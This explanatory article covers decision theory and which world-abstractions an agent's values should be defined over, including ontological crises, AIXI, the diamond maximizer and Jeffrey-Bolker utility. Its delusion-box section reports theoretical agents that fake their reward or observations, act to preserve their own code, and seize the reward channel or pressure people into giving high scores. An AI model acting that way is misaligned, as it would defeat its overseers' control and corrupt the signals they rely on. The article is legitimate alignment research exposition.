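# Which world-state abstractions an agent's values should be defined over

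## What does it mean to define values over an abstraction of the world?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should fit together with its beliefs and values. An agent is anything that weighs options and acts, such as a person, a robot, or a piece of software. In the standard theory, an agent has an internal world-model, which it uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will do. It also has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number representing how much the agent values it. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability under that action.

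The theory leaves open what an outcome is. It could be a stream of sensations, an arrangement of particles, or a state of affairs such as "my sister is well". The choice matters mainly because no actual agent has a complete and final picture of the world. As an agent learns, it may come to describe the world in quite different terms from those it (or its designer) first used to specify what it wanted.

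The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holiday destinations to explain where utilities come from. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can measure how strong these preferences are relative to each other by offering her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, then adjusting the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so a scale from 1 to 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and lead to the same choices. But "Cardiff" is already a drastic simplification, because a single number stands for all the ways a week there could go, with rain or without.

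### World-models, observables and abstractions

Some researchers define "world-model" more strictly than others. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies the term to any learned representation that captures at least some aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use it for an estimate, with bounded error, of the probability that a given action moves the environment from one state to another. They proved that any agent that achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals, at a bounded failure rate, has such a model, in the sense that an algorithm can compute it from the agent's choices alone. The algorithm gives the agent either-or goals and records which alternative it pursues, since the choice is evidence of which was likelier to succeed. *General Agents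 Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that randomise, although the estimate extracted from a randomising agent is worse.

So a capable agent has a world-model even if nobody built one into it. But the original proof takes the list of states as given, so it does not settle how the agent itself divides up the world. That division is the agent's ontology, meaning the set of states, objects and variables its world-model uses to describe the world. A cook and a chemist can both predict when onions in a frying pan will burn, but the cook's ontology contains onions, butter and heat, while the chemist's contains sugars, proteins and reaction rates.

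An agent can measure some variables in its ontology, called observables, and must infer the others, called latent variables, from them. For example, it can measure the height of the mercury in a thermometer and infer the temperature of the surrounding air. In *The Pointers Problem*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth stresses how many variables are latent. Our eyes detect photons and our ears detect vibrations, so we have to infer trees, rocks, cars, other people and even atoms. A smiling face is close to an observable, but people usually care about whether the person is happy, which they have to infer. Zhu warns against confusing a latent representation with the state of the world. The state belongs to the environment, while the agent builds the representation from its history of observations and actions, and the two need not match one to one.

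An abstraction is a map that treats many detailed states of the world as one, or the coarser variable that the map produces. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, and its temperature summarises their motions in one number. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses a gas at equilibrium as a standard example of a good summary. Well-separated chunks of the gas share one temperature, and for someone who knows it, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about another. "Person" similarly summarises a body of cells. The person remains as cells die and divide, and we can recognise a friend without counting cells. Agents with limited computing power have to work on several such levels at once. The article *Ontology identification* on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, gives the example of an agent that thinks about wings for aerodynamics,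 atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering.

### When an abstraction can carry a utility function

Let W be the set of detailed states, Z a set of coarse states, and f the abstraction that sends each w in W to a coarse state f(w) in Z. Let U(w) be the utility of the detailed state w. The abstraction can carry the agent's values if there is some function u on the coarse states such that

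U(w) = u(f(w)) for every w in W.

Such a u exists exactly when f never merges two states that differ in utility. If f maps w₁ and w₂ to the same coarse state, u assigns that state a single number, so U(w₁) and U(w₂) must be equal. Conversely, if all the states behind each coarse state have the same utility, u can assign that utility to the coarse state. Researchers use a closely related condition in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from numerical rewards. For example, *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) assumes that merged states earn equal rewards for every action.

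*Separability*, a chapter of a decision theory text by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, illustrates the idea with a person who has two basic desires, to be rich and to be famous. Worlds fall into four classes, according to whether she is rich and whether she is famous, and all worlds in a class are equally desirable to her, whatever else happens in them. If wealth contributes 2 and fame contributes 1, the four classes have utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0. She can ignore differences between worlds in the same class, but she cannot merge any two classes, because their utilities differ.

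An example with four detailed states shows how the condition can hold or fail. An agent wants a room to be warm. The room is either warm or cold, and a fallible thermometer on the wall reads either "warm" or "cold". The abstraction f keeps only whether the room is warm or cold, and the abstraction g keeps only the thermometer's reading.

| Detailed state | Utility U | f (keeps the room) | g (keeps the reading) |
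|---|---|---|---|
| Warm room, reading "warm" | 1 | warm | "warm" |
| Warm room, reading "cold" | 1 | warm | "cold" |
| Cold room, reading "warm" | 0 | cold | "warm" |
| Cold room, reading "cold" | 0 | cold | "cold" |

The map f passes, with u(warm) = 1 and u(cold) = 0. The map g fails because it merges the first state with the third, so any number u gives the reading "warm" is wrong for at least one of them. An agent with values over g would value a match under the thermometer as much as a working radiator.

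### Why the coarsest abstraction is not automatically the best

The difficulty in the example is that the variable the agent can see, g, is the one that fails. Three quantities from information theory help measure how much this matters. Suppose the room is warm half the time and the thermometer is right 90% of the time, whether or not the room is warm.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The condition of the room has an entropy of 1 bit. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one variable once another is known. For the condition of the room given the thermometer reading, it is about 0.47 bits. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a believed probability distribution is from the true one, as the average number of extra bits of surprise that result from using the believed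 distribution. If an agent thinks the thermometer is right only half the time, when it is actually right nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.53 bits.

The agent can value the room's actual warmth despite the remaining 0.47 bits of uncertainty. When the thermometer reads "warm", the probability of a warm room is 0.9, so the expected utility is 0.9, and the agent can compare that with the expected utility of turning up the heating. Requiring certainty would rule out most of what people care about. In Wentworth's example, someone went missing ten years ago, and one may hope that this person is living a happy life and never find out. The agent needs a probability for the valued variable and some idea of how its actions would change that probability.

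The condition U(w) = u(f(w)) doesn't supply this, and it is easy to satisfy, since a map that merges no states satisfies it for every utility function. The coarsest map that satisfies the condition merges all states of equal utility, so its output amounts to the utility itself. This seems harmless in the thermometer example, where the coarsest map is f, but not in another of Schwarz's examples. A person looking for a flat cares only about size, location and price. They score one flat 1 for its 40 square metres, 2 for its central location and −1 for its £500 rent, for a total of 2. A large, cheap flat in a dull suburb might also total 2. The coarsest map puts both flats in one class, "worth 2", and discards size, location and price.

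The variable "worth 2" preserves everything the agent values, but it is a poor variable to work with. A letting agent's listing doesn't contain it, so the flat-hunter has to estimate size, location and price first, and the world-model must include those finer variables anyway. A very coarse variable can also be hard to predict from its own past. Abel's *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a map that keeps only the vertical coordinate of a position, and notes that no model of transitions between the resulting coarse states will track the detailed ones perfectly. Ease of prediction is also not enough to make a variable useful. As Zhu points out, an encoder that turns every history into the same constant predicts its next output perfectly but is useless for decisions. It could represent the values only of an agent that was indifferent between all states.

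The choice of abstraction also matters when the world-model changes. Suppose the flat-hunter discovers that the advertised rents leave out heating. If price is a separate variable, she can correct the prices and recompute, but if she kept only "worth 2", she can't tell which flats the news affects. Too much detail creates a different risk, because a utility function over the exact positions of particles depends on there being particles with exact positions. Wentworth and Lorell start from the observation that two models can make exactly the same predictions about observables and still have radically different internal structures. So even if a variable is useful in today's world-model, an equally good or better model may not contain it.

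### Four candidate domains and the ontological crisis

The domain of a utility function is the set of things it assigns numbers to. Four candidates for this domain recur in the literature, and they differ in how well they meet these requirements.

Sensations are the easiest to estimate, because the agent already has them. AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power, maximises the reward it receives as part of its input. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc grants that revisions to the agent's world-model don't affect this goal, because the set of possible input sequences stays the same. He still finds it unsatisfactory, because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment, and the reward is only a proxy for those. An agent that values its sensations has the same problem as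 the one that values the thermometer reading.

A second option is to define values over the complete fundamental physical state of the universe, including every quark or field value. Abram Demski calls this view "reductive utility" and argues against it in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. Reductive utility depends on the world itself instead of on appearances. But if the agent values beauty or consciousness, the utility function must include a way to detect them in a description of quarks.

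To show that utility need not work this way, Demski sketches the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the agent assigns values to propositions, such as "it won't rain tomorrow", and these need not be defined in terms of fully specified worlds. Schwarz's chapter *Utility* also treats propositions as the objects of desire. Someone who wants tea wants to drink it, and merely owning a cup of tea locked in a safe would not satisfy them.

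The remaining candidate is the latent variables of a learned model. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining an artificial agent's utility over a model of the environment that the agent learns. The designer writes the utility function before the model exists, so they have to describe the valued objects in advance and rely on something in the finished model fitting the description. Hibbard accepts that nothing may fit, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. Wentworth thinks that human values already take this form and carry the same risk. For example, a person can sincerely value the happiness of ghosts. The candidates overlap somewhat, since a proposition can be about a latent variable, and the theories differ partly in whether they treat propositions or latent variables as basic.

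An agent faces an ontological crisis when it stops believing in the ontology in which its utility function is defined. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that has been taught classical physics and whose goal is to maintain a particular temperature in some region of space. In the agent's ontology, the movement of atoms determines temperature and therefore utility. If the agent then adopts a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not refer to them at all. The agent can now predict the world better, but it can no longer tell how desirable any state of the world is.

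In the notation above, u is intact, since the agent still ranks one temperature above another, but f no longer works because it took arrangements of atoms as its input. The utility function as the programmer wrote it contains no instruction to look for a successor to temperature in quantum physics, though one exists and would look obvious to a physicist. The agent needs a procedure for rebinding, which means restating a utility function in a new ontology so that it applies to what its author meant. De Blanc proposes such a procedure for simple models.

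People's values seem to survive changes in fundamental physics largely intact. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest in *Embedded Agency* that this is because everything humans value exists only in high-level models, so a radical shift in low-level knowledge leaves those values unchanged. In a footnote, they add that they would also like to be able to say what happens when the high level shifts. People can go through such a shift without any new discovery in physics. LessWrong's article on ontological crises gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. The believer's goals came from a specific view of life and may stop making sense without it, and the person has to rebuild a set of preferences around the new view of the world.

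## Can values be defined over sensations or over fundamental physics?

An agent would never face an ontological crisis if it valued something that no discovery could remove from its picture of the world. Sensations seem to qualify, because every theory the agent might adopt has to predict them. The fundamental level of physics also seems to qualify, because everything else consists of it. Researchers have tried both ideas on idealised agents with vast computing power, so any failure must come from how the designer specified the goal.

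### Why AIXI's goal survives every change of theory

At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are computer programs that compute a sequence of percepts from its actions. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses count for more. As Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains, AIXI learns by discarding programs that conflict with its history. It then takes the action with the highest expected total future reward under the remaining programs.

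Suppose the best surviving program models planets moving under Newton's laws, and AIXI drops it for one that models curved spacetime. The two programs may share no internal structure, but both output percepts in the same format, with the reward in the same place. AIXI can add up the rewards the new program predicts without translating anything.

The designer still has to decide how to value a history that ends. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI so that it can maximise any continuous utility function over histories of actions and percepts. But some programs predict part of a history and then output nothing more, and no algorithm can weed them all out. Such a program might be predicting the agent's death, in which case the utility function needs a value for a history that stops there, or it might have failed to make a prediction.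 In one of their examples, an agent can earn 1 per step safely, or 2 per step with a 50% chance at each step that everything ends. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the standard calculation gives 1 for always playing safe and 2/3 for always gambling. That calculation counts everything after the end as zero, but a designer could choose another number.

### The delusion box

The bigger problem is that the agent may get the sensations it values without changing anything else in the world. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this with a hypothetical "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's sensors. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace the environment's output with anything it likes. The paper considers four agents that resemble AIXI but differ in what they value.

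| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each observation | Sets the reward to the maximum at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, the sooner the better | Outputs the shortest sequence that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Outputs a sequence that is easy to predict |
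| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out many hypotheses | Avoids constant use, because its own program teaches it nothing |

The argument for the reinforcement-learning agent is a short calculation. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box yields at least p, since the reward is 1 whenever the box exists. Leaving it alone yields at most pr + (1 − p), which generously assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. The first exceeds the second when

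p > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, if not before. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. The threshold is always below 1 as long as honest work earns less than the maximum reward, and exploration can raise the agent's confidence above it.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence, because it halves the value of its goal for every step of delay. If the goal would take ten steps of real work but could be satisfied by three fake observations, a probability above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%, that the fake observations will work is enough. Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments but don't claim to have rigorously proved all of them.

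They then add a threat by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best possible reinforcement-learning agent now acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its original code. It can set its own reward to 1 for as long as its code stays intact, so the only remaining danger is a change to that code. Because this agent falsifies only its reward, it can keep watching the world for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must also falsify their observations, so they can no longer see those threats.

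*Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) argues that having people hand out the rewards themselves wouldn't help, because the agent could seize the reward channel or force people to submit high scores. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That agent shows that valuing sensations need not lead to self-deception. But it avoids the delusion box because it seeks surprising observations, which doesn't help a designer who wants an agent to keep a room warm.

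People can avoid deceiving themselves in this way. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard judges from his mental model of his dogs, which are out of sight in the kitchen, that they are reasonably happy, and he wants to keep that model accurate. The difficulty with an artificial agent is specifying which part of its model represents the dogs before it has learned the model.

### Looking for diamonds in a program

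*Diamond maximizer*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives a test case for this question. The task is to specify an agent that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The utility of a whole history of the universe is roughly the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way.

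Diamond is a useful example because it is so simple. If we couldn't specify an agent that promotes diamond, we couldn't blame the complexity of the goal, as we might with human happiness. The easiest version of the problem also runs the agent on an unlimited computer outside the physical world and removes any other agents like it. The remaining problem is how to connect "diamond" to the agent's world-model.

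Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two gaps in the designer's knowledge. The designer may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since there could be something more fundamental than quarks. And even a designer with perfect knowledge of physics may not know how the agent's model represents diamonds.

The second gap alone defeats the obvious approach of replacing AIXI's reward with a count of diamonds. Arbital uses a version of AIXI that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. Suppose its sensor is a webcam. The designer knows what a program's output means, because it has to match the bits from the webcam, but the agent treats the rest of the program as a black box. The program might contain a model of the world that is accurate down to the atom, but nobody has specified the model's format, and there is no general rule for calculating a number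 of diamonds from an arbitrary program.

Arbital's extreme example is a program that simulates a large universe, finds a superintelligent civilisation that evolved there, and gets it to predict the webcam's bits. To count diamonds, the utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its thoughts, and identify a concept resembling diamond. Even then, the count would be available only if the civilisation had already worked out how much diamond there was in the world outside. AIXI's reward stays defined when the theory changes because all its hypotheses share an output format, but they may have nothing else in common. The designer could instead reward webcam images of diamonds, but then the agent would do best by taking control of the webcam, as with the delusion box.

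### AIXI-atomic and the giant computer

To get around the black boxes, Arbital describes a designer who knows about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics, and who builds this physics into every hypothesis. The resulting agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms. Each atom is a token with a number for its element, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the carbon atoms (number 6) that are bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. This count works in every universe the agent can consider.

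Arbital also makes the agent's task easier by assuming that the simulated physics reproduces everything the designer has observed so far, with ad hoc rules where necessary. Each simulated universe contains a single computer on which the agent runs, and a fixed rule converts simulated light hitting the webcam into bits. The agent assigns a prior probability to each universe and updates these probabilities as real webcam data arrive. For each available action, it adds up the diamonds it expects in each universe, weighted by that universe's probability, and takes the action with the highest total.

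If the agent lived in a universe of classical atoms, this might work. In our universe, it will eventually see the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. A physicist would conclude that atoms have parts, but AIXI-atomic has no such hypothesis, so it has to find the simplest arrangement of classical atoms that would produce the same webcam data. According to Arbital, that arrangement is an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and uses the results to control the webcam.

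The agent now regards our world as a simulation that contains no carbon tokens and therefore no diamonds. It can count diamonds only in the outer universe that houses the giant computer, so it chooses its actions for their effects there. It would value a diamond factory on Earth only for the factory's effects on that outer universe. Arbital doesn't predict what the agent would actually do.

### Disbelieving in quarks and not caring about them

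It is natural to describe AIXI-atomic as having a false belief. But we could equally say that it believes in quarks and cares only about diamonds made of fundamental, indivisible carbon. Arbital points out that the two descriptions imply exactly the same behaviour, and a little algebra shows why. Let C be the set of classical universes and Q the set of quark universes. Let P(w) be the agent's prior probability for universe w, and U(w, π) the utility it expects there from following plan π. If every quark universe has the same utility k, whatever happens in it, the expected utility of the plan is

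Σ P(w)U(w, π) over the universes in C, plus k · P(Q).

The second term is the same for every plan, so it can't affect which plan ranks highest. If the agent instead gives the quark universes zero probability, the term disappears, and the ranking again depends only on the classical universes.

Suppose an agent gives classical universes a probability of one in a million. It must choose between a plan that makes a trillion diamonds if quarks are real and none otherwise, and a plan that makes one diamond if classical atoms are fundamental and none otherwise. If the agent is indifferent between all quark universes, it picks the second plan, as would an agent certain that there are no quarks.

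So adding quark universes to the agent's hypotheses is not enough. If the utility function still counts tokens of type 6, it will give every quark universe the same value, because none contains any, and the agent will behave as before. The utility function has to change along with the beliefs. The common-sense change is to decide that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and to count those. This is a case of rebinding, and according to Arbital there is no known candidate formula for it. (De Blanc's procedure applies to small models with a finite number of states.) A formula might also have to settle questions of value, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon or, in the human case, whether a chimpanzee counts as a person.

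A utility function written in terms of modern physics would avoid this particular mistake, but people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something more fundamental may underlie them.

The problem could also arise from computational discoveries, which, according to Arbital, are likely to come much earlier than discoveries in physics. A realistic agent can't track every atom, so it will keep looking for representations that take less computation. For example, it might start with a list of bonded carbon atoms and later replace the list with a single entry giving a crystal's type, size and position. Its physical theory hasn't changed, but a utility function that searches for tokens of type 6 no longer finds any.

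### Proposed repairs

Arbital's first suggestion is to give the agent a more legible set of hypotheses, called a transparent prior. The agent would express its hypotheses in a restricted language, rich enough to describe any computable environment but organised into objects, causes and categories. Ideally, the hypothesis that best predicts the webcam would already contain diamond as a category, say number 803,844. The designer's program could then search the list of categories for one that fits a description, such as things that bond to four similar things in a tetrahedral pattern, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. It could repeat the search each time the model changed.

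Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* contains a worked example of this approach. The environment has three hidden true-or-false variables, and the agent has two sensors, which observe two of them. The variables follow a fixed cycle but depart from it 1% of the time. The utility function gives the agent 1 whenever its guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed". The agent can also use a delusion box to overwrite both sensor readings. Once the agent has learned the right model, the quoted phrase refers to exactly one variable. Hibbard proves that the agent then does not use the box, because faking its readings would make its future guesses less accurate.

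The example depends on the slips and on the description fitting exactly one variable. In a fully predictable environment, the agent could learn the cycle and would then have no reason to keep looking. Arbital also points out that if a restricted language has no natural way to describe the actual environment, the best hypothesis may use the language to simulate another program that simulates the environment. The diamonds would then be hidden in a black box again, much as AIXI-atomic's classical atoms ended up simulating quantum physics.

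Another suggestion is a multi-level map, a single world-model that covers several levels of description and how they relate. The utility function could refer to diamonds at one level and keep its meaning while the agent revised the levels below. Arbital reports that nobody has worked out how to do probability theory with such maps, even given unlimited computing power, and suggests starting with two levels. The agent would also need a way to handle disagreements between levels. *Embedded Agency* notes that a disagreement may be harmless, since high-level models are only approximations, or may mean that one level needs revising.

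The agent could also ask its programmers what they meant, but it would first have to identify them, and "programmer" is one more concept in its ontology. An agent whose instructions describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms may not recognize them if it models the world as quantum fields. Identifying the programmers as whoever appears on a certain webcam avoids this, but it brings back the problems of valuing sensations and may fail if the webcam is replaced.

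A commenter on the Arbital page doubts this last difficulty, arguing that whatever process taught the agent what a programmer was should also work under the new physics. On this view, the whole problem arises because the diamond example leads people to write a model of the world by hand, which everyone agrees is a dead end. The objection is a good one against hand-coded ontologies. But the commenter also notes that the existing alternatives define behaviour directly in terms of the agent's perceptions, and accepts that getting an agent to care about things in the real world seems to be a real problem.

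### Later formal work on the diamond problem

Two later proposals try to define a goal that means the same thing in every ontology, so that it never needs rebinding. Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) defines a state of the world by its observable consequences, meaning the probabilities of everything the agent might observe under each possible course of action. Two states that no experiment could distinguish count as the same state, even if they have different labels in the agent's models. Kosoy defines rewards over these states and proves that for any such reward that meets a continuity condition, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of it.

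The agent doesn't need to run that experiment all the time. Kosoy imagines an agent making paperclips inside a closed box, where opening the shutter to look ruins the paperclips. The agent has to learn from occasional checks and then keep the shutter closed. Such a goal is as independent of theory as AIXI's, and the agent can pursue it without seeing its reward. But a fake diamond that no experiment could expose would count as a diamond. A designer who can define diamond only in terms of classical atoms also still has to convert that definition into observable consequences, and Kosoy leaves open how to do this.

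In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Alexander Appel take up the diamond maximizer. Their agents describe every universe by the computations it runs. Roughly, a universe runs a computation if something in its physical state depends on the result. The designer picks any theory of physics in which diamond has a clear definition and writes a program that simulates that physics. The agent treats a history full of diamonds as real if the actual universe runs the simulation of that history. The utility function can therefore stay defined in the designer's chosen physics while the agent's own theory of physics changes.

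Kosoy and Appel don't know how to apply the method if the chosen theory involves chance. They also accept that definitions based on different theories might agree in our universe but differ in others, and they regard the choice between them as a matter of definition. It is also unclear whether a quantum universe runs a simulation written in classical physics, and the agent's behaviour depends heavily on the answer. Awkwardly, if a diamond exists wherever the right computation runs, then a sufficiently faithful simulation of a diamond is a diamond, and the agent might build computers instead of crystals.

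In the original version, an agent also could never prefer that the universe run fewer computations, so the destruction of everything was always the worst possible outcome, although people can easily imagine worse. Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to that version. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction by changing the rule that determines which computations a universe runs. Ogren also points out that goals defined over computations are trivial to compare across agents, because they all have the same domain. By contrast, each agent like AIXI has a goal defined over its own actions and observations, so it is hard to say what it would mean for two of them to want the same thing.

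## Can an agent value propositions instead of whole world-states?

AIXI-atomic could count diamonds only in a complete, atom-by-atom description of a universe, so it found none in ours. People don't seem to need a complete description. Someone deciding whether to go for a swim compares swimming with staying at home, and leaves nearly everything else about the universe unspecified. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski uses a decision theory that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s to argue that a rational agent can do the same.

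### Reductive utility and the button

Demski argues against reductive utility, which defines values over complete physical worlds, so that the physical facts about a world fully determine how good it is. Reductive utility also requires the utility function to be computable, meaning that a program can take any world, described as an infinite string of bits, and calculate its utility to any desired accuracy in finite time.

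Demski gives a counterexample to the claim about computability, which may look harmless because an agent presumably has to calculate its utility function to use it. In the example, there is a button you can push. Pushing it on any day is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. We can write each world as a string with one digit per day, with a 1 on the day you push the button and 0 on every other day.

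Suppose a program could calculate the utility of every such world to within 1. Given the world in which you never push the button, it would read some finite number of zeros, say a million, print a number no higher than −9, and stop. But the world in which you push the button on day 1,000,001 starts with the same million zeros. The program would print the same number for that world, whose utility is 10, so no such program exists.

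A program reads only finitely many digits of its input before it stops, so a computable utility function must be continuous, meaning that two worlds that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. This excludes some preferences people might have. For example, one commenter on Demski's post would rather not live in a universe where something will eventually destroy all life, but no finite stretch of history can show that this will never happen.

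A defender of reductive utility might be glad to exclude such preferences. Suppose pushing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n. Every day is then a worse choice than the day after it, but never pushing it is the worst choice of all, so there is no best plan. Wyeth and Hutter require continuous utility functions because an optimal policy may not exist without continuity. Demski would rather keep the preference and give up the guarantee of an optimal policy, because a theory of rational preference shouldn't rule out something a person might coherently want.

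### Desirability without complete worlds

In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, an agent has a stock of propositions, which it can combine with "and", "or" and "not". It gives each proposition a probability and a desirability, which is roughly how welcome the news would be that the proposition is true. If A and B are exclusive, meaning that they can't both be true, the desirabilities must satisfy

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

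The desirability of "A or B" is the average of the desirabilities of A and B, weighted by their probabilities. Broome (1990) illustrates this in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* using the example of a refreshing swim with friends, during which the swimmer might get cramp. If swimming without cramp has a desirability of 10, swimming with cramp has −30, and the chance of cramp is 5%, then the desirability of swimming is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−30) = 8. The −30 is itself an average, because a swimmer with cramp might or might not drown.

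Bolker's axioms assume that every proposition the agent thinks possible can be divided into more specific ones, without end. So no proposition describes a single complete world, and none is a final outcome whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs. In the reductive view, the agent starts with utilities for whole worlds and averages them to get the value of a proposition, such as that it goes for a swim. Jeffrey and Bolker require only that the values the agent gives to different propositions be consistent with one another. Propositions about tables have the same standing as propositions about quarks, since the agent infers both tables and quarks from experience.

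The agent can now evaluate its situation with the button using a probability q for the proposition "I never push the button". The desirability of its situation is 10(1 − q) − 10q, or 10 − 20q. Suppose it starts with q = 1/2, for a desirability of 0, and divides the other half of the probability among the days on which it might first push the button, with 1/4 for the first day, 1/8 for the second, and so on. After one day without a push, q rises to 2/3 and the desirability falls to about −3.3. After two days, q is 0.8 and the desirability is −6. Each update takes simple arithmetic, although no program can compute the utility function over complete worlds. Pushing the button immediately has a desirability of 10, so the agent does that.

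### When a valued proposition divides

Suppose an agent gives "a diamond is made" a desirability of 10 and has never heard of isotopes. It then learns that carbon has a common form, carbon-12, and a rare, heavier one, carbon-13. To keep the arithmetic simple, imagine that each diamond contains only one of the two, and that a new diamond has a 0.99 chance of being carbon-12 and a 0.01 chance of being carbon-13. Let x and y be the desirabilities of making each kind. If "a diamond is made" keeps its desirability of 10, the axiom requires

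0.99x + 0.01y = 10.

Infinitely many pairs satisfy this equation. Here are four of them, taking 0 as neutral.

| Carbon-12 diamond (x) | Carbon-13 diamond (y) | What the agent cares about |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Diamonds of either kind |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | Almost only carbon-12 diamonds |
| 10.2 | −9.8 | Making carbon-12 diamonds and preventing carbon-13 ones |
| 9 | 109 | Carbon-13 diamonds far more than carbon-12 ones |

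The axiom excludes some pairs, such as (10, 0.1), which averages 9.901, so an agent with those values would have to lower its desirability for diamonds in general. But the value of the rare carbon-13 diamonds is almost unconstrained, because the agent can add 99 points to it for each point it takes off carbon-12. The four agents would be equally pleased to hear that someone had made an ordinary diamond of unknown type. But if someone offered them a machine that makes only carbon-13 diamonds, one of them would pay to have it scrapped and another would want it more than anything else in the table.

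The obvious choice is (10, 10), which gives each kind the value of the whole. That seems right for isotopes, but the same rule would make a swim with cramp as good as a swim without it. Whether a new distinction matters depends on the agent's values, and coherence doesn't settle it. Coherence also doesn't require "a diamond is made" to stay at 10. An agent that learned about isotopes and set all three desirabilities to 3 would also satisfy the axiom.

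The agent in Bolker's axioms has a set of propositions that already contains every distinction it will ever draw, but a real agent's set has to grow. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds an operation to Jeffrey's framework that lets an agent split coarse propositions into finer ones as its understanding develops. In a later essay, *coherent care*, Demski takes no side between Jeffrey's framework and its main rival. He says he wants to understand ontology shifts in which the set of events itself depends on the agent's state of mind.

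### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage's rival theory keeps states of the world separate from outcomes. An act assigns an outcome to each state, and Savage's theorem derives the agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences among acts. Applying the theorem therefore requires a list of outcomes, and Savage worried about where the list should stop. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he imagines a person who makes one grand decision about how to live. People make actual decisions in what he calls small worlds, which ignore most of the distinctions that the grand decision would involve.

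In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. Each of these outcomes seems definite in the small world but is a gamble in the grand world. The convertible will be worth its fragility only if Jones manages to arrange a long holiday somewhere warm, and buying either car would be a mistake if someone in the family were about to fall ill and cause a financial emergency.

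Suppose the holiday has a probability of 1/2, and the convertible is worth 3 to Jones with the holiday and 1 without it. Having no car is worth 0 either way. A small world that treats "convertible" as one outcome gives it a utility of 2. A ticket that wins the convertible only if the holiday happens is worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 to Jones. Someone who assumes that a convertible is always worth 2 can explain Jones's preferences only by giving the holiday a probability of 1.5/2, or 3/4. If the prizes had been worth the same with or without the holiday, the same method would have given the correct answer of 1/2.

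In general, the small world's probability for an event is the true probability multiplied by how much better one prize is than the other if the event happens, divided by how much better it is on average. Savage shows that a small world can satisfy all his postulates and still have the wrong probabilities. He also found that the utilities are correct as averages, as the 2 is here. The error doesn't appear if the value of the prizes is unrelated to the event, as with the numbers drawn in an ordinary lottery, but to check this we would have to know about the grand world. Savage thought that people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution". According to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Savage said it would be "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world.

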